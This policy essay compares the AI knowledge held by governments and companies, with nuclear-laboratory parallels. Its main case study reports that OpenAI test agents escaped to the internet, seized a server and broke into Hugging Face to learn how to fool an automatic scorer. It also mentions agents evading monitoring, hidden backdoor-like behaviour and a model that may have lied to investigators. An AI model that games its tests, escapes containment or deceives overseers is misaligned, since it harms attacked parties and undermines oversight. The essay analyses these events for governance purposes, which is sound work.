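More public machines are on the way. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux, the Genesis Mission's first supercomputer, went live at Oak Ridge in November. The weapons agency, NNSA (2026), has announced two for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. Solstice is the only public machine in the table that comes within a factor of five of Abilene. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will stand. He thinks that Equinox, like Lux, will run as a dedicated region of Oracle's cloud inside the laboratory's data centre. If so, the company would provide the machine and the government the building, which is nearly the reverse of the arrangement at wartime Los Alamos.

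The companies' advantage in money is larger still. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and, by the companies' own forecasts, $720–740 billion for the year. Some of that pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. In July, the Department of Energy launched $5 billion of funding for the Genesis Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*), an amount the four companies spend in a little over two days.

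But compute is the least exclusive of the companies' assets, because anyone with enough money can rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. A government would be one more customer, which is roughly what Zhang meant by a tenant, but the leading AI companies are tenants too.

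A single training run also needs less computing power than these totals suggest. An H100 can do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision used for training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that, so Venado's 2,500 GPUs would manage about 10^18 a second. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Venado could do that in 67 days. OpenAI's GPT-5 would take about two years, based on Epoch AI's much less certain estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, would take nearly 16 years.

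Solstice would be about a hundred times faster than Venado. On the same estimates, it could do the GPT-5 run in about eight days and the Grok 4 run in about two months. So if the Department of Energy builds Solstice, it will have a machine big enough for a final training run on the scale of the leading models of 2025. These times don't allow for breakdowns or for the experiments engineers run to find out what to train. Companies use much of their compute for those experiments and much of the rest to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total, nearly seven times as much compute as Solstice would have.

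The gap in capacity may also widen before Solstice opens, because the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Training methods and the skill of using them

Companies used to publish much more about how they train models. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any. Stanford HAI found that in 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and only four with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the amount of training data, or the training time for some of their largest models.

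Jared Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that these secrets are worth little because training large models never gave anyone a lasting advantage. His main evidence is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 and published an account of how it did so. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at each step, and the company trained it with unusually low-precision arithmetic. Both techniques are publicly documented. Grogan compares DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

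DeepSeek's reported training cost is an unfair basis for comparison because it covers only the final training run of its base model and leaves out the earlier research and trial runs. Developers learn from trial runs which ideas fail, but they rarely publish the failures. A newcomer with DeepSeek's report could copy the method that worked, but would have to repeat many of the failed experiments before improving on it.

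Grogan also points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less initial compute than GPT-4.5 and got a better model, because it put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour with feedback and practice tasks. He concludes that huge training runs no longer protect anyone. If he is right, the example weakens his own argument, because more of a model's ability would come from choices about tasks, feedback and grading, and companies disclose little about these.

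Large training runs also demand practical skill. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, mostly caused by faulty hardware. Engineers have to keep the run going, notice when the model has stopped learning properly, and decide whether to continue or go back to an earlier saved copy. Written instructions help, but people probably learn most of this by doing it, as the weapons designers did. Nobody seems to have interviewed dozens of AI engineers about how long the trade takes to learn, so there is much less evidence about them than about the weapons designers.

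Unlike bomb designers, AI companies can practise this skill whenever they can afford to, so several of them have it, in China as well as the United States. Their engineers can also take the skill to a new employer more easily than weapons designers can. In California, an AI engineer can usually join a competitor the week after quitting, because state law voids most non-compete agreements. Trade secret law still protects documents and code, but it does little to stop engineers from using their judgment at a new company.

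Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025, and by July 2026 it had published Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). This suggests that a well-funded group of experienced people can build a large model from scratch in about a year and a half, though Inkling was not the best model available. Nearly all these moves have been between companies. Methods also change quickly, so someone who left frontier AI work two years ago knows less about current practice than someone who left last month.

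### Data, test results and incident records

Companies are secretive about the text they use in the first stage of training, but Grogan notes that it comes mainly from web pages, digitised books and public code. Anyone can collect these, although courts are still deciding how much of this is legal. Cleaning the data takes skill. Stanford HAI credits careful selection and the removal of duplicates for the results of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, built OLMo and publishes its training data and code, which any government could use as a starting point.

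Usage data is harder to replace. Millions of people use the leading models at work, and the companies can see what they ask for, where the models get stuck and which answers people correct. Grogan, who otherwise dismisses the companies' advantages, concedes that if they have any lasting advantage in data, it is this. A public laboratory could not collect comparable records without offering a product that people liked as much. It could buy the companies' records or demand them, but they contain private conversations. The records probably go out of date more slowly than models do, since accountants and programmers will want help with much the same tasks next year.

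Companies also hold records of their own safety tests and incidents. The public learns of these mostly when a company chooses to publish them or when an incident gets into the news. A Fudan University commentary on the AI Index reports that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in the latest count. It also reports that developers disclosed less about their data and models over the same period, and that their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40. The rise in incidents may partly reflect wider use and more press attention, and neither count can include incidents that companies kept to themselves.

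Outsiders cannot recreate a company's records of how it developed a model. A public institution can test a model after its release, sometimes better than the developer did, but it cannot go back and observe how an earlier version behaved during training, or find out which safeguards the company tried and abandoned. A record of why a safety measure failed in 2025 could still be useful in 2028, long after people have stopped running the model.

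A company has nearly complete control over an unreleased model, but only for a short time. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased in May 2026. That label generally means only the developer and chosen partners can use a model. Before release, outsiders know only what the company tells them about the model's abilities. After release, customers can use it and public bodies can test it, though the weights usually stay secret.

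### How far behind are open-weight models?

Model weights are the easiest of these assets to copy. A company can keep its weights secret for years, but the secret matters less once someone else publishes an equally good model. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of how long a company's exclusive advantage in capability lasts.

Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. The change is small, and the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and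 scored 158, which is within that margin. Taken at face value, the scores put Kimi K2.6 slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier.

Most other estimates are longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, using GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for the same skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, published on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The gap is probably because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look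 better than they are. If so, the private benchmarks are more accurate, and four months is too short.

Any figure for the lag also depends on what it measures. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a programmer writing as yaroslavvb (2026) measures how much earlier a closed model first scored as well as each open model. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. But it was still well short of the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 on the index he used, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. Nobody could know in June how long open models would take to gain the remaining nine points. All these estimates also compare open models with closed models that the public can use. The lag would be longer if the comparison included models that the companies have built but not released.

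Even so, a model several months behind can do a great deal. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated model of January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Two months later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A government could get such abilities by downloading the models, but so could anyone it considered a threat.

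The lag could easily grow, because open-weight models depend on companies choosing to publish them. Meta became known in this field for its open Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but it too offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. Some developers of open models may also rely on distillation, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which can keep them within a few months of the leader but cannot put them ahead.

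### What a laboratory would have after downloading Kimi K3

A national laboratory could download Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026. According to Tunguz, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. To run the model, just holding the weights takes 35 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and 48 would leave a more comfortable amount of working memory. The typical university in Pruet's account, with 50 to 100 GPUs, could run one or two copies, and Venado could run about 50.

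From the first day, the laboratory would have a working model that it could use on classified data without sending anything to a company. A copied bomb design was much less useful, because the Soviet team still needed four years to build a bomb from what Fuchs had given them. Moonshot could not switch the model off, change it or raise the price. This is Grogan's main argument to governments; he writes that a state that "holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms". The laboratory could also train the model further on its own data, and its scientists could study how the model works internally, which customers of a closed model generally cannot do. The scientists would also learn a good deal about post-training from this work.

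They would learn much less about how to build a successor. Weights do not reveal the data that produced them, the experiments that failed or the reasons for Moonshot's choices, and they do not come with Moonshot's records of how customers use and misuse the model. If Moonshot had trained the model to behave badly in some rare situation, the laboratory could not reliably find out, and an American weapons laboratory would have to take that possibility seriously with a Chinese model. When a better model appeared, the laboratory would have to wait for someone to publish an equivalent or start buying access.

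Grogan is right about models already downloaded, but a government that relied on downloads would depend on foreign companies continuing to publish. It could reduce this risk by using the downloaded models to train people who could one day build their own, though a state-built rival may not be worth the cost.

### What stays private, and for how long

The companies have a short lead in capability. If the pattern of the past two years holds, an open-weight model will probably match a frontier model's capabilities four to ten months after the frontier model's release. Before release, the developer has almost exclusive access to the model. Published ideas spread within months, and compute can be bought. The skill of running very large training jobs will stay mostly inside companies for as long as only companies run them, but it isn't any one company's secret, and a public institution could build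 it by hiring and practising.

AI companies' usage data and their records of tests and incidents remain exclusive to them even after others have comparable models. Nobody publishes this material the way some developers publish open-weight models, staff who leave cannot lawfully take it, and a national laboratory with its own excellent model would still not have it.

The second premise is therefore strongest for two groups of officials. The first group wants the world's best model before anyone else has it, as did the commissioners who called for a Manhattan Project in 2024, and a lag of even four months defeats that purpose. The second group wants to know whether a company's models are safe. These officials can accept the lag, but they need the company's records, which don't come with a downloaded model. The premise is close to false for scientists who want to apply a capable model to physics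 or biology using data that the laboratories already own.

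## Information asymmetry between the state and the owner of a technology

Officials who want to know whether a model is safe depend on records that only its developer has. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other does not, and they distinguish two forms. Hidden information is what only one party knows, such as a used-car seller's knowledge of the car's gearbox. Hidden action is what one party does unobserved, as when an insured driver takes less care. An AI company has hidden information about what its model can do and how it behaved in tests. Its hidden actions might include cutting a safety test short to meet a release date or letting a worrying experiment run over a weekend.

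Economists usually analyse both forms as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it and knows more about it. The principal can reduce hidden information by demanding disclosure and punishing lies, and can reduce hidden action by watching the work or paying by results. Paying by results works poorly when bad results are rare. Suppose carelessness raises a company's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 to 5 percent. After ten years, about three in five careless companies would still have a clean record, and nobody could tell them from careful ones by their records.

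AI companies fit the principal-agent framework imperfectly because they work for their investors and customers, not for the government. Unless a government is buying the model, it is more like a chemical plant's neighbour than its owner, and it has to legislate for rights that a principal would write into a contract.

### Knowing, verifying and building

People who say governments lack AI expertise may mean that officials do not know some fact, cannot verify what a company tells them, or could not build the model themselves. These problems differ enormously in how much they would cost to fix.

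If officials only lack information, disclosure is enough. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot currently see inside AI companies. It gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), and how it divides its compute.

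Readers still can't tell whether those figures are right. Checking the figures requires access to the original records and the skill to interpret them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use compute and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. A state has independent competence if it can check a company's technical claims without relying on the company. The American and British governments have set up bodies to test models partly to gain this competence.

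Building a frontier model costs far more than checking one, because it also requires compute and experienced engineers. Accountants can audit banks they could not run, but the abilities to build and to check a model overlap. An auditor who has never trained a large model may not know which log to ask for, or notice that one is missing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's AI safety law, SB 53, divides the work. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. To use that power, officials need to know enough to recognise a bad argument about a model, even if they couldn't build one.

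### Who could check the weapons designers?

Nuclear weapons also created an information asymmetry, but within the state. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had to tell President Truman what the staff at Los Alamos already knew, that the country had no assembled bombs ready for use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the commission to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed, but most members of Congress outside the committee voted money for weapons they knew very little about.

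The information gap between officials and weapons designers mattered most when officials had to decide whether to stop nuclear testing. They needed to know whether the weapons would stay reliable without tests, and had to ask the few dozen experienced designers, many of whom opposed a test ban. Economists call this hidden information, and state ownership did not remove it.

Owning the weapons laboratories gave the state ways to deal with the information asymmetry. The government owned the laboratories' files, so no designer could withhold a calculation as a trade secret. The Atomic Energy Commission could also pay someone else to repeat a contractor's work. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, to compete with Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a physicist who had left Los Alamos, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, had argued that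 Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers had opposed creating a rival. The first two devices Livermore tested, in 1953, exploded with much less force than planned, but by 1960 the navy was carrying Livermore's compact warhead on Polaris submarines.

After the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, an official who doubted an estimate from Los Alamos could ask scientists there for a second opinion. They had the same clearances, similar computers and their own test results, and as rivals they had a motive to look for mistakes. Their opinion was very useful for judging whether a design would work, but much less useful for judging a test ban, because both laboratories wanted to keep testing and the University of California ran both.

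A senator today probably understands AI training no worse than a senator in 1955 understood nuclear implosion, but control of the evidence has moved from the government to companies. In 1955 a company applied to the government for a permit to read secret reactor data, whereas in 2026 the company owns the logs, the weights and usually the contract for the computers, and outsiders negotiate with it for access. AI companies are rivals, as Los Alamos and Livermore were, and each would probably like to find a mistake in another's work. But the government cannot give one company's files to another, the way it could share files between the two laboratories.

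### How much a company's word is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows what independent testing can add to a company's own report. Of 1,000 hypothetical new models, 100 are dangerous in a way officials care about. The company reports a real danger half the time and never reports one that does not exist.

The company therefore reports 50 of the 100 dangerous models and calls the other 950 models safe. Fifty of those 950 are dangerous, so a "safe" report lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 to 5.3 percent. A public body then checks the 950 with a test that catches 60 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. It flags 30 of the 50 dangerous models and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 830 models that pass, 20, or 2.4 percent, are dangerous.

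A test that catches only 20 percent of dangers, with as many false alarms, leaves 40 dangerous models among 850, or 4.7 percent. Officials would have learned almost nothing from testing 950 models.

| What officials have | Dangerous models left | Harmless models left | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the model | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A "safe" report from the company | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
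| That report and a clean result on the weak test | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| That report and a clean result on the strong test | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

In general, if *p* is the prior risk, *r* the share of dangers the company reports, *c* the share the test catches and *f* its rate of false alarms, the risk after a "safe" report and a clean test is

*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

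Better reporting can reduce risk as much as better testing. If the company reported 80 percent of dangers, a "safe" report alone would lower the risk to 2.2 percent, with no false alarms. The strong test produces 120 alarms, 90 of them false, and officials would probably have to ask the company for its records to identify the false ones.

Officials also don't know *r*, the share of dangers the company reports. A "safe" report lowers the risk from 10 percent to 1.1 percent if the company reports nine dangers in ten, but leaves it at 10 percent if the company never reports any, and the report would look the same in either case.

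The model leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make testing look better than it is. It assumes that the public test finds the dangers a company missed as reliably as any others. In practice a company may miss a danger because it is hard to find, and then the public body will probably miss it too. A company that knows the test can also train its AI model to pass. Even with an honest tester, the catch rate may fall. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

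One reason for this asymmetry may be how much compute a tester has. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models keep improving as they use more compute on a task, well beyond the most they used per task in training. A tester with little compute would then see only part of what such a model can do.

The calculation also assumes that a model is either dangerous or not, and that harm occurs after the test, although in July 2026 it occurred during one.

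### Kaplan's correction

Two cases from 2026 illustrate these gaps, and the milder one concerns training compute. AI companies usually keep secret how much compute a training run uses, for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer.

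Outsiders had some warning that their estimates of AI developers' compute were uncertain. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after he published an article. The company told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic chose whom to correct and when. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its estimates of each developer's compute were more tentative than its usual data.

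Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. On 22 November Pachocki had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers refine its behaviour. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the curve as including three unreleased models from August, September and November, the latest markedly more capable than anything Anthropic sold. Rivalry between companies can therefore bring out facts, as it did between Los Alamos and Livermore, but only those the companies are willing to share.

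The mistaken estimates mattered because lawmakers use training compute to decide which models to regulate. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said this threshold could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish thinks may affect his own company more than most others. backslashN (2026) had a similar worry about some proposed treaties in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, which was that inspectors who watched only the largest computing clusters would overlook smaller ones that were already big enough.

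Outsiders learned something new from Kaplan's statement, but they would need Anthropic's training records to verify it. The statement is also vague: Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to the same post, pointed out that it covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more than 10^26 operations.

The correction is partly encouraging for a public laboratory. On the assumptions used earlier for the planned Solstice machine at Argonne, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 12 days, so the Department of Energy may soon have enough compute for a final training run of this size. But if Anthropic needed less compute than outsiders thought, more of its lead must come from methods, which a government cannot buy as it can buy chips. McCandlish likewise credited a large part of recent progress to better algorithms.

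### Who knew what in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and it is the source of most of the following dates.

| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents reach the internet without permission and exchange messages | A team inside OpenAI |
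| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server | Responders, but their leaders miss the significance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack | The public, still without a culprit |
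| 20 July | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, including about the sighting in May and the alert in June |

The public learned of the first sighting about three months after OpenAI's staff did. Hugging Face, the victim, did not learn who had attacked it for roughly ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

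But for most of that time OpenAI's leaders didn't know either. On 17 July the company asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Even under a strict duty to report break-ins, an honest company would have had nothing to report about Hugging Face on 14 July. In the worked example, the company's silence about half of all dangers could come from concealment or from this kind of ignorance. Penalties for lying would help only with concealment, though they might make a company look harder for dangers.

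OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing records. Two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Hugging Face's logs provided evidence outside OpenAI's control. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, there would have been no such logs, and outsiders would have known only what OpenAI told them.

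OpenAI released the facts in stages. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed the Hugging Face attack on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and a week later it said the second model was a research prototype never meant for release. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack. Even the August report omitted the specific prompt that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also reported that OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products offer. An outside tester using those products could not have recreated those conditions.

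### What METR's investigators could see

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spend six days on its premises. They took no payment and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually clear about what they could not examine.

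OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The scope did not include the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype.

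Within those limits the access was generous. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the improvised message board. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, and they revised their report substantially as a result. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This was a meaningful check, though OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the messages.

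The investigation by Wijk and colleagues corrected at least one of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators could not have discovered this from outside, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning.

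The three investigators still depended on OpenAI for almost everything. They could not search its systems themselves or run the prototype, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. There was too much text for them to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

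Governments had less access than METR. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, which McCandlish blames on the law's reliance on compute. The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and the prototype never reached it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, that California's attorney general had issued a subpoena to compel more details. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the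 weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

If the government had owned OpenAI's premises and records, as it owned those at Los Alamos, it could have chosen the dates and the questions itself, kept the prototype running for its investigators, and had a second laboratory repeat the test. It would not necessarily have found out any sooner, because the on-call staff who let the test continue in June would still have had to understand why the alert mattered and tell someone.

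## How governments can obtain private AI knowledge

A government that does not own a company's knowledge can ask for it, compel disclosure, buy the company, or try to develop the same knowledge itself. The argument's third premise is that none of these works at an acceptable cost and speed. Depending on the route, the government may get documents, which here include test results, training logs, code and model weights, or only the use of a running model. The working skill of people who have trained frontier models is the hardest to get.

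### Thirty days with a new model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create classified benchmarks that measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

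The framework therefore lets officials use a nearly finished model, mainly to test how well it can hack. It does not entitle them to the weights, the training logs or the company's own test results, and access comes with protections for the company's intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that participating companies may face "more probing questions" about training data and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Companies don't have to answer these questions. The research prototype that helped attack Hugging Face would probably not have been subject to the 30-day review, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

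The Congressional Research Service also noted that the framework would leave gaps if a major developer stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The first worry was realistic. In late June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

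Outsiders cannot judge the other two gaps because they have not seen the framework. Officials met their deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It makes sense to keep the benchmarks secret from the companies whose models officials are testing, but it is harder to see why the unclassified rules on access should be secret too.

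### The American and British testing bodies

The American government also has a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its parent institute had earlier signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

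ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a struggling centre that gets $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the centre will soften its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

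If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the centre's $10 million would pay 25 people for a year and leave nothing for compute. OpenAI, whose models it is supposed to test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year. The British government founded it in 2023 and staffed it partly from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its research director, and the technical staff grew to more than 100. Companies gave the institute access by agreement, since no British law required them to. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests of more than 30 models. Its researchers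 had found a way around the safeguards of every system they attacked, though some newer models took them far longer.

The British institute is the best evidence that a government can learn to check AI models for a small fraction of what a frontier company spends. Its staff learn how models fail by attacking them. This gives the state some independent expertise, but it doesn't teach anyone to run a training job on a hundred thousand chips, and the institute still sees only what each company agrees to show it.

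### Federally funded centres as assessors

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists, would use the laboratory model directly to assess AI models. It criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors, while cleared officials keep the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, already divides the work this way.

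Liu's candidates for assessing AI developers include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the relevant agencies. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from those developers. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the contracts already exist.

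The proposal fits the existing rules on these centres' access to proprietary data. But the centres are more independent of AI companies than of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list and is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors. Because the framework is voluntary, assessors could check whether the NSA had measured a model properly, but they could not demand the company's training records.

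### What Brussels and the American states can demand

European officials have stronger powers on paper. In August 2026 The Next Web reported, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the European Commission had gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, including details of how a developer trained its model and on what data. It can also evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and for an evaluation it may ask for source code as well as ordinary access. It can restrict the model's sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

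These demands are credible because regulators can close a market to companies that refuse, much as drug regulators can withhold approval until a company supplies its trial results. This power works less well for models that a company does not release. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argued that the Act did not cover such tests because it exempts research. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

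The Commission also has to protect the trade secrets it receives. It can use a company's training records to enforce the Act, but it cannot pass them to a public laboratory that wants to build a competing model. Most compelled disclosure is limited in this way, and companies would fight it much harder if it weren't.

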